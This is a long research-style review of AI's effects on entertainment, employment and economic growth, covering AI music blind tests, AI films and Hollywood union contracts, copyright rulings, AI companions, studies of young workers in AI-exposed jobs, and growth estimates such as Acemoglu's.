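The most quoted blind test is Deezer's, in which 9,000 adults in eight countries heard three songs and judged whether each was fully AI-generated. Two were, and 97 percent of people "failed". Deezer didn't define failure in its announcement. If passing meant judging all three songs correctly, random guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. Only 3 percent passed, so many listeners must have made the same mistake, such as taking a convincing AI song for a human one. All three songs were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy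 Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Three songs are a very small sample of AI or human music.

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test, in which people heard pairs of songs, one by an independent artist and one that a user of the AI song generator Suno had shared online. The results cover 308 people who recognized a famous Beethoven piece in a final check and knew none of the other songs. When these listeners picked one song as the AI one, they were right 53 percent of the time for random pairs, little better than guessing, and 66 percent of the time for pairs of similar songs. People who had played an instrument for many years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music.

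People who can't tell AI songs from human ones may still prefer one kind. Figueiredo and colleagues cite a study by Grötschla and colleagues in which people generally preferred AI songs to closely matched songs by independent artists. Knowing the source can reverse that preference. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which people who didn't know the source preferred the AI music 66.7 percent of the time, while people who did know rated the human music 80 percent higher.

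AI can therefore probably already match little-known professional musicians, at least when listeners don't know that AI made the music. Whether it can match current hits is less clear, because the two larger comparisons used independent artists. Even LEAP's slow scenario for 2030 included AI making a three-minute song that people in a blind test would judge as good as one from a major record company. AI may well reach that level early, but because of the label effect it might still not win many fans.

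### Films with AI in them, and films made of it

Film and television companies have adopted AI quickly for work that viewers hardly notice. Netflix used generative AI on around 300 titles in the first half of 2026, mostly after filming had finished (Lang, 2026, *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*). The company also said it had used AI to make 17 minutes of a documentary "twice as fast and at ..." (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to make 17 minutes of a documentary*). If the documentary ran for 90 minutes and every minute would otherwise have cost the same, the total saving would be about 9 percent. Netflix chose this example to present with its quarterly results, so its typical savings are probably smaller.

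Films made entirely of AI images are only just reaching theaters. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film made by about 31 people, opened in Los Angeles on December 4, 2026. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind. The Academy ruled it ineligible for the Oscar for animated features, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). It is too early to know how many people will pay to see it.

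China's first AI feature, from Bona Film Group, has failed at the box office (Lang, 2026, *China’s First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office*). It cost $1.5 million (Loynds, 2026, *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster*), which is very little for a feature film. Months earlier, *Niu Lai*, an animated film with a budget of about $200, had earned almost $10 million after people made fun of it online. One flop is weak evidence about AI films in general, but the contrast shows that a low budget helps little if nobody is curious about the film.

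Making images cheaper also doesn't reduce a film's other costs, such as distribution and advertising. Suppose a studio spends $60 million making a film and $40 million distributing and advertising it. If AI cut the cost of making it by 90 percent, the studio would still spend $46 million. Many more studios could then afford to make films, and advertising might become more expensive as they competed for the same audience.

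### What Hollywood's contracts allow until 2030

The contract between the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and the main American studios makes it risky to replace actors with AI. Union members approved it with 91 percent of the ballots, and it runs from July 2026 to June 2030, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The contract distinguishes two kinds of AI performer. A *digital replica* copies a real actor, who generally has to consent and be paid. A *synthetic* looks like a real person but isn't recognizable as anyone in particular and has no human voice behind it. Tilly Norwood is a much-publicized example of a synthetic.

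Under the contract, producers state that they don't intend to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value". They must show this value even over a digital replica, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). They must also notify and bargain with the union. If they break these rules, the union can seek damages in arbitration greater than a human actor would have earned.

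"Significant additional value" has no agreed definition. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios rejected a simpler rule, the "Tilly Tax", which would have made them pay the union as much for a synthetic performer as for an actor. The union's chief negotiator expects each case to take about a month. For a small part, the delay and the risk of damages could easily cost more than hiring an actor. But a studio that could save tens of millions of dollars with an entirely synthetic cast might take the risk.

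The writers' contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps the protections writers won in 2023. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* says these include promises to tell writers when material they receive comes from AI and not to force them to use AI tools. Both contracts also require companies to notify the union if they license members' work to train commercial AI. The Writers Guild says the union can then ask to discuss payment, but the contract summaries mention no right to block a license.

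These terms will probably keep synthetic actors rare in big American productions until 2030. They do much less to slow the use of AI for scenery and effects, and they don't bind independent filmmakers or studios in other countries. If a film with a synthetic cast becomes a hit, it may well come from outside Hollywood. Hollywood studios would then ask for looser terms in the next negotiations.

### Games and books

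AI has become very good at rebuilding a game's source code from the finished program. By October 2026, hobbyists were using it to do this for commercial games, which used to take teams of volunteers years, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this work suits AI because a computer can compare the result with the original. A new game has no original to compare with, so although developers can check automatically that it doesn't crash, people have to play it to find out whether it is fun. AI is therefore likely to make games cheaper to build before it makes them better.

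A more radical idea is to generate the game world while someone plays. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turned a written description into a scene that a user could explore at 24 frames a second, and kept it consistent for a few minutes. Many commercial games last dozens of hours, and a door opened in the first hour should still be open in the tenth. A game's publisher would also have to pay for computing power as long as anyone kept playing, whereas an ordinary game can run on the player's own machine. Improving the model's memory and using cheaper chips would reduce both problems, but ordinary games with AI-written code and artwork will probably spread first.

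AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave 2049 as the median date for AI that could write a bestseller. AI can already write good short passages. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writers' versions when the AI had only instructions and examples, but they preferred the AI's versions after the researchers trained it on each author's complete works.

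A 90,000-word novel is 200 times as long as those passages, and its plot has to make sense throughout. Even so, 2049 now looks much too late as a forecast for when AI will be able to write a novel that could sell. A bestseller also needs buyers, and if readers avoid books they know AI wrote, an author who hides AI's help could reach the bestseller list years before an openly AI-written novel does.

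### Copyright and licenses

In 2025 an American appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted. Anyone in the United States may therefore copy a film made by AI with no human author. This gives a studio that hopes to sell sequels and toys a strong reason to keep people involved in the creative work, though someone who uploads thousands of background tracks has much less to lose from a lack of copyright.

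So far, court rulings on AI training have raised the cost of AI more than they have slowed its development. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that the company did not need authors' permission to train AI on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Only a large AI company could afford that. Other courts may be stricter, especially if authors can show that AI's output reduces sales of the books it was trained on.

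Licensing deals remove a legal risk, but they can also restrict where AI-generated work is released. In late 2025 Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the song generator Udio, and Warner Music settled with both Udio and Suno. Universal and Udio planned a service where people could make and play songs but not release them elsewhere. If other record companies insist on similar terms, making AI songs could become a popular pastime while AI's share of ordinary streaming stays small.

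### Will cheap supply win anyway?

Many listeners say they don't want AI music. In Deezer's 2026 survey, which again covered 9,000 people in eight countries, 80 percent wanted labels on it and 67 percent thought AI could lead to a loss of creativity. Among Americans, the share who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year, to 37 percent. People are more tolerant when AI only helps, and 45 percent would accept their favorite artist using it to produce, mix or master songs. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits from evidence that listeners want labels.

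In a survey, 41 percent of people who stream music said they would like to filter out AI songs. Deezer planned to add a switch in December 2026 that removes these songs from search results, and how many people use it will be more informative than their survey answers. If only 2 percent of users turn it on, the objection to AI music is weaker than the survey suggests. The switch won't affect songs made partly with AI, which are harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026).

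People who expect cheap supply to win can cite its volume. Deezer receives 90,000 AI songs a day, or about 33 million a year. If only one in a million could become a hit, that would still be 33 hits a year. Much listening is also background for work or sleep, when few people care who the musician is. *Dream machine* cites one report that AI generates 56.9 percent of new independent songs in China, and another that a company produces 3,000 AI podcast episodes a week.

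But somebody has to find the 33 hits, and at three minutes a song, one day's AI uploads would take more than six months to play nonstop. Recommendation software could sort them by trying each song on a few listeners, but Deezer has chosen not to allow this. The few companies that run streaming services may therefore affect AI's share of listening as much as song quality does. They also have a financial motive to promote AI music if they can pay lower royalties for it.

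If human listening to AI songs now makes up 0.3 percent of plays, and the ratio of AI plays to other plays doubles every year, AI will account for half of all listening in a little over eight years. If it doubles every two years, that will take about 17 years, still before 2046. Growth could stop much earlier, because many fans care about musicians as people and pay to see them perform. AI will probably supply a large share of background music by the mid-2030s, but it is much less likely to account for most of the music people choose by name.

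Some forecasters expect faster change. Wendel cites a study for CISAC, an international body that represents creators, which found that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028. AI songs made up 1 to 3 percent of plays on Deezer in late 2026, so a loss that large looks unlikely in streaming unless the bigger services start to promote them. Composers of advertising music could lose work sooner, because their customers are companies that want to save money.

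### AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, emotional support or simulated romance. As entertainment, they have an advantage over AI songs and films because users don't have to search through millions of options to find one they like. A companion adapts to each user, and the conversation is always new.

LEAP's panelists forecast the share of adults who would say they use AI in this way at least once a day. The median expert expected it to rise from 6 percent in 2025 to 15 percent by 2030 and 30 percent by 2040. These figures imply that growth will slow. The ratio of daily users to everyone else would nearly triple in the first five years, and if it kept growing at that pace, 57 percent of adults would be daily users by 2040.

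Even if 15 percent of adults used AI companions, this might not take much time away from other entertainment. If each of them talked to a companion for half an hour a day, the average across all adults would be 4.5 minutes a day, far less than most people spend watching television. Companions would have to become much more absorbing, or replace some of the time people spend with friends, to change how a typical adult spends an evening.

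A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Gallup's 33 percent can't be compared directly with LEAP's 6 percent, because it includes people who don't use AI companions daily.

Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the study can't show why. Companions might make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with others. Lonely people might also be more likely to try a companion, which could even be helping them. A move to a new city could cause both the loneliness and the use of AI. About 93 percent of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person, so most companion users can't have turned to AI because they had no friends. To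 separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use a companion and others to go without, then follow both groups for months.

Safety concerns can slow the spread of AI companions, though they hardly affect songs and films. In late 2025 Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, after lawsuits from parents whose children had died or come to harm. If a good experiment showed that companions make people lonelier, governments might extend such limits, and LEAP's forecast of 30 percent for 2040 would look too high. Doctors might start to recommend companions if the experiment showed that they help.

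## Jobs

AI can do a large part of someone's work without replacing them. Hospitals kept their radiologists partly because reading scans was only about a third of the work, and partly because cheaper readings led to more scans. The effect on office employment also depends on which tasks AI still can't do and how much more work customers will buy once it costs less.

### From a task to a job

Suppose an accounting firm employs 100 people to keep the books of small businesses. The job consists of ten tasks that take equal amounts of time, and AI learns to do four of them, such as entering receipts and matching payments to invoices. People still have to do the other six, such as asking a client about a suspicious payment. Each set of books now takes 60 percent as much staff time as before, so 60 people could do the same amount of work.

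The firm can also charge less, which should bring in more customers. If demand grows by 10 percent, it needs 66 people. If demand doubles, it needs 120, more than it had before AI. New tasks would raise both figures. The second row of the table shows the case where staff must check AI's work and the checking takes as long as one of the old tasks.

| Staff needed, starting from 100 | Demand grows 10 percent | Demand doubles |
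|---|---|---|
| AI does four of the ten tasks | 66 | 120 |
| The same, with one new task | 77 | 140 |

If AI does 40 percent of the work at a firm of 100 people, demand has to grow by 67 percent for the firm to keep them all without giving them new tasks. If wages were the firm's only cost, AI were free and the firm passed on all the savings, prices would fall by 40 percent, and customers would have to spend at least as much in total as before. Demand for bookkeeping is unlikely to grow that much, because a small business needs only one set of books however cheap they are. Such growth is more plausible for legal advice or custom software, which many people go without because of the price. But wages are usually only part of the price. If they are half of it, the same automation cuts prices by only 20 percent, and demand still has to grow by 67 percent.

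Even with weak demand, the firm may shrink without ever dismissing anyone. If 12 percent of its staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will go from 100 people to 66 in a little over three years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) cites older research suggesting that firms facing new technology may cut hiring before they lay off existing workers. This would hurt the people the firm would otherwise have hired, many of whom have just left college.

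### The estimate that 47 percent of jobs were at high risk

The most famous estimate of jobs at risk comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. It put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation over "perhaps a decade or two", but left out demand and new tasks.

Frey and Osborne started with descriptions of 702 occupations from a US government database. They worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 of these by hand, according to whether machines could do all the work. They then chose nine characteristics that make work hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation, and trained a statistical model to predict the labels from them. The model gave each occupation a probability of automation. They classed anything above 70 percent as high risk, and 47 percent of American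 workers had jobs in that class.

Critics objected that the method rates whole occupations, although two people with the same job title may do very different tasks. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of what individual workers do. They estimated that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk, because many people in occupations rated as high-risk also did things that machines couldn't, such as dealing with customers.

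Both figures are estimates of what machines might be able to do, not forecasts of job losses. The lower one isn't necessarily more reassuring, because many people could lose their jobs even if much of the work can't be automated. The accounting firm, for example, could lose a third of its staff with only 40% of the job automated.

The United States now has over 20 million more jobs than in 2013, and unemployment has fallen from about 7 percent to 4. The 47 percent figure has been wrong so far if read as a forecast of mass unemployment, though the two decades don't end until 2033. It also looks too high as an estimate of capability, because the high-risk group included many drivers, cooks and shop workers, and machines still can't do most of that work.

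Some parts of Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations have held up worse than their total. They gave taxi drivers an 89 percent chance of automation, but robotaxis still make only about one in 200 American ride-hailing trips. They gave graphic designers 8 percent and developers of software applications 4 percent, yet these are now among the jobs where AI is most useful and where economists are looking for the first job losses.

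Newer studies mostly rate tasks by their *exposure* to AI. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the working time that current AI could save. In the most widely used version, by Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. By that measure, about 19 percent of American workers could have at least half of their tasks affected.

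Exposure scores are also flawed because they average over a job's tasks. AI that drafts documents instantly may save a law office little time if a lawyer must approve each document before the next step can start. Murugan and colleagues also point to research suggesting that the expertise needed for the remaining tasks may predict pay and employment better than the share of tasks that AI takes over. Pay may rise if AI does the easy parts of a job, because fewer people are qualified for what is left, or fall if AI does the hard parts, because more people can do the job.

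Exposure also varies between countries. Office and knowledge work makes up 61 percent of employment in the United States but only 14 percent in India, so the American evidence on jobs may be a poor guide to much of the world.

### What forecasters expect by 2030

LEAP's median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10 percent. The typical expert saw a 75 percent chance that the share would be at least 9 percent. Murphy and colleagues put the share in November 2024 at 4.1 percent, the midpoint of a range from 1.6 to 6.6 percent. The panelists had seen an older estimate of 2 percent, and some might have given higher forecasts if they had started from the newer one.

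Workers are still paid for the hours in which AI assists them. If AI makes those hours 25 percent more productive, as the 2024 survey figures implied, and assists with 18 percent of all working hours, output per hour would rise by about 4.5 percent. Employers could then do the same work with about 4 percent fewer hours, and most could make a cut that small over several years without dismissing anyone.

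The panel's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 percent between the time of the survey and 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if the past trend continued. That would leave about 4.5 percent fewer white-collar jobs in 2030 than the trend implies.

Dario Amodei made a far more drastic forecast in May 2025, when he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The one-year mark has passed, and the five-year mark is May 2030. The American labor force has about 170 million people, so 10 percent unemployment would mean about 10 million more people out of work than now. To reach that level by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 250,000 a month.

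Losing half of entry-level office jobs wouldn't by itself raise unemployment to Amodei's range. If the country has 32 million white-collar jobs, on a fairly narrow definition, and a quarter of them are entry-level, eliminating half of those would put 4 million people out of work and raise unemployment to between 6 and 7 percent. To reach Amodei's range, AI would also have to displace many experienced workers, or the lost spending would have to cause a recession. Fairlie and Wu report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

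Other forecasters expect smaller and later job losses. The median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is for overall American employment to be 1 percent higher in 2027, 0.5 percent lower by 2030 and 4 percent lower by 2035. A panel run by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, expects unemployment of about 4.4 percent in June 2027. A small majority of the panel think AI will be at least a mild drag on employment over the next year, while 35 percent expect a net gain.

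*Workforce in motion*, by the consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), suggests that the United States could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. It still estimates that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) in declining occupations may need to move to new ones. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. A country could therefore keep unemployment low even as the skills of millions of people lose much of their value.

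### Layoffs and missing jobs

Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, far below Amodei's range, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Unemployment can stay low while hiring stalls if few people are entering the workforce, or if those who can't find work stop looking, since the official rate doesn't count them.

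Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers normally lay off or dismiss each month. The count misses firms that shrink by leaving posts empty. Some companies may also have blamed AI for layoffs that had little to do with it, a practice critics call "AI washing", because this sounds better to investors than admitting to poor sales or to hiring too many people during the pandemic.

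Monthly figures suggest that companies' explanations for job cuts are an unreliable guide to AI's effect on employment. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total. By October the number had fallen by 97 percent, to 1,265. AI improved over those months, so a change in its ability to replace people can't explain the fall. A few large announcements probably accounted for much of the peak, and companies may have become more reluctant to mention AI.

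A company can also cut jobs to pay for data centers and AI subscriptions, even if AI doesn't take over the work. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas said in April that AI was taking the money for jobs, whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves. Workers laid off for this reason might get their jobs back if AI spending fell.

Goldman's own model gives a larger effect than the layoff count. In June it put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, still less than a twentieth of the monthly rise that Amodei's lower figure would require. The bank sees the losses mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs, and finds that industries that use more AI tend to have weaker job growth. In late October a Goldman memo warned that the effect had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services,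 according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

Some of the jobs AI creates are in building data centers. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centers is 319,000 above its normal trend. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this estimate would be misleading, because they are a count of announcements rather than a change relative to a trend. A graphic designer also can't easily become an electrician, and the construction work ends when the buildings are finished.

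The largest estimate of losses comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

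The 1.5 million shortfall depends heavily on the assumed trend. The institute assumed that white-collar jobs would keep growing as they did from 2005 to 2019, which would have led to about 33.4 million jobs instead of 31.9 million. The gap would disappear if the underlying growth rate had slowed by only about two thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, for example because the workforce was aging. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, so it is stronger evidence of a problem in office work.

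The cause need not be AI. April 2023 came soon after a hiring boom in which companies, especially in technology, hired more people than they turned out to need. Interest rates had also risen steeply, which makes it more expensive for companies to expand. The researchers name both as possible causes. The shortfall is already about 4.5 percent of the trend figure, which happens to match the shortfall implied by LEAP's forecast for 2030. However, the panel used a different trend and expected white-collar employment to grow, so its forecast may prove too optimistic.

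### Young workers in exposed jobs

If firms use AI to avoid hiring, the effect should appear first among people looking for their first serious job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in records from the payroll company ADP, using firms with a total of 3.5 to 5 million employees. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups.

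Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore have 19 percent fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent.

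The details match what the accounting firm did. Firms hired fewer young workers for jobs exposed to AI, but the young workers in those jobs didn't leave or lose them more often than others. Their employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or rose where people use it more as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, than knowledge from experience.

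They also tested other explanations. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records since 2018.

| After allowing for differences in | Shortfall in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
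| All three | 8 |

Of the three adjustments, the one for education makes the biggest difference. With all three, the plausible range runs from a shortfall of 19 points to a gain of 3, so AI exposure may have had no separate effect. Something else could have reduced demand for graduates in general. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for education hides part of its effect. The study also found a similar pattern in jobs that don't require a degree, which supports AI as a cause.

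*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reached a similar result with government data. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Changes in interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, and some of the trends had already begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

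The speed of the fall is a reason to doubt that AI caused it. Hiring dropped almost immediately after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms had reorganized any work around it and the models made frequent mistakes. Employers might have hired less because they expected AI to improve, but in one experiment, employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate without changing their hiring plans.

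*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case against AI as the cause. It uses unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk that someone in a given occupation would be claiming benefits. In exposed occupations, this risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and leveled off after it. The risk also followed interest rates closely. Once the analysis allowed exposed jobs to react differently to interest rates, it found no significant extra effect in the period after ChatGPT's release.

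New graduates often can't claim unemployment benefits, so those records could miss the people a hiring slowdown hurts most. Frank and colleagues also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated from 2021 onward were less likely than earlier graduates to enter exposed jobs, and that gap also opened before ChatGPT. The claims data end in October 2025 and the data on job starts end in December 2024, so neither covers the much stronger AI of 2026. Both are evidence against AI as the original cause of the decline, but they are less informative about why the shortfall in the ADP data kept widening after interest rates had peaked.

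Fairlie and Wu studied the summer of 2026, when the effect should have been easiest to see. They used the government's monthly household survey to track people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group always rises in summer, but the rise in 2026 wasn't unusual compared with earlier summers or with older graduates. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

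Young people could be missing out on exposed jobs without being unemployed, since a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a café counts as employed. But according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, young graduates are less likely now than in 2017 to work in jobs that don't need a degree, so a general shift into such work doesn't seem to explain the difference. ADP's customers may also be atypical. The firms in the Stanford sample are larger than average and have more exposed jobs, and national surveys show a smaller gap. The household survey also includes few recent graduates, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

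Remote work is another possible explanation. In June 2026 Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, linked remote work to the rise in youth unemployment. Managers may be less willing to hire beginners whom they can't train in person, and AI can also help with many jobs that people can do from home. Allowing for remote work reduced the gap in the ADP data only slightly, but Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of a link in 2026.

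AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed jobs, particularly since 2025, but 19 percent likely overstates its effect. The damage to the whole labor market is small so far. Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculates that even if every young worker missing from the most exposed jobs were unemployed, they would account for only 0.1 percentage points of the rise in American unemployment since November 2022. In Denmark, nearly everyone in workplaces that encouraged chatbots used them, yet researchers found no measurable change in earnings.

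### Which statistics would show displacement first

The national unemployment rate would be one of the last figures to show a gradual loss of office jobs. Employers can stop advertising jobs within days, and their staff can then shrink for years as people leave. These are the main figures to watch, roughly in the order they would change.

| Statistic | Late 2026 | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
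| Entry-level share of job postings in industries that use a lot of AI | 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June | The share also falls if employers advertise more senior posts |
| Hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | Further behind other jobs than a year ago | Remote work, and falling demand for graduates |
| Dismissals of experienced workers in exposed jobs | No general rise | A recession |
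| Pay in exposed jobs | Little change in base pay | Firms may keep only their best-paid staff |
| National unemployment | 4.0 percent | People who stop looking for work |

Job postings change first but are the least reliable measure, because AI makes it easier for companies to advertise jobs they don't seriously intend to fill. Payroll records are more reliable and still available quickly. The Stanford researchers published results for June 2026 in August, whereas the Census Bureau paper, from May 2026, reported employment declines only through mid-2025. Hiring figures by age and occupation are therefore probably the best early warning, especially if they come from several payroll companies with different kinds of customers.

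A rise in dismissals of experienced workers would be more alarming, because it would mean firms wanted to shrink faster than people were leaving. If the accounting firm had to shrink from 100 people to 66 in one year, 12 would leave anyway and it would have to dismiss 22. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California, but they found no such rise in their own national data.

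A substantial fall in interest rates would help show whether AI has reduced hiring of young accountants and programmers. If their hiring then recovers along with the rest of the economy, AI was probably a minor cause. If hiring recovers everywhere except in jobs where people use AI to do whole tasks, AI becomes much harder to dismiss as a cause. Researchers would still need to check whether the firms that cut back were the ones that adopted AI. Firms that adopt AI often differ from others in size and growth, so a randomized rollout across a large employer's offices would give a clearer answer.

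## Economic growth and financial markets

If AI lets an accounting firm do the work of 100 people with 66, the other 34 can produce something else, and the country becomes richer. Economists measure such gains with *total factor productivity*, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labor and equipment. AI could raise it by making existing work cheaper and by speeding up the research that leads to new products.

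If AI could do nearly all work, growth might also lead to faster growth. Today a country can build more machines but not more workers. With capable AI and robots it could build both, and the new workers would build still more. Some economists think this could make growth many times faster than it has ever been.

### Why the slowest necessary step limits growth

Suppose half of an economy's workers do work AI is good at, such as writing software, and half do work it is bad at, such as caring for frail people. Output per worker grows by 20 percent a year in software and 1 percent in care. If people always want software and care in the same proportions, workers have to keep moving into care, because making the software takes fewer of them every year.

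| Year | Share of workers in software | Growth of the whole economy that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.7% |
| 11 | 15% | 3.5% |
| 21 | 3% | 1.5% |

Software improves as fast in year 21 as in year 1, but by then so few people work in it that further improvement adds almost nothing to growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The assumption that people consume software and care in fixed proportions is extreme. People buy more of what gets cheaper, so growth would fade more slowly, and it would not fade at all if AI could also do care work. Forecasts of explosive growth therefore depend on AI being able to do almost everything, including physical work.

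### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first released in 2024, he multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving in that share.

- AI can help substantially with tasks that make up about 20 percent of the economy.
- Using it will be worth the cost in 23 percent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of the economy.
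- It cuts the labor cost of these tasks by 27 percent on average. Labor is a little over half of their total cost, so the total saving is about 14.4 percent.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn.

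The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate a much larger gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points *a year*, according to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The next table changes Acemoglu's inputs one at a time until the result falls within that range. The new input of 50 percent is roughly what Eloundou and colleagues found when they counted tasks that need extra software built around a language model. The other new inputs are only illustrations.

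| | Tasks AI can help with | Share worth automating | Labor cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| More tasks | 50% | 23% | 27% | 1.7% |
| More of them worth automating | 50% | 80% | 27% | 5.8% |
| Larger savings | 50% | 80% | 40% | 8.5% |

The last row works out to about 0.8 percent a year. The share of tasks worth automating causes the largest jump, and it is also Acemoglu's weakest input. His 23 percent figure comes from a study of computer vision, where companies often had to pay for a custom system. A language model that can already do thousands of tasks costs far less to apply to one more.

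Both estimates cover only savings on work that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Acemoglu names four ways AI could raise productivity. His figure counts two of them, automation and help with the tasks that remain. Neither estimate includes faster research, the main reason some people expect explosive growth. The 0.66 percent is best read as an estimate of what the AI of 2024 could do for the economy by 2034, and models have improved a great deal since 2024.

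### What economists expect by 2030 and 2050

Karger and colleagues, who include staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the most detailed survey on the question between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers paid experts $100 an hour, but only 147 of the 4,866 they contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, though weighting the answers to correct for this changed the results little.

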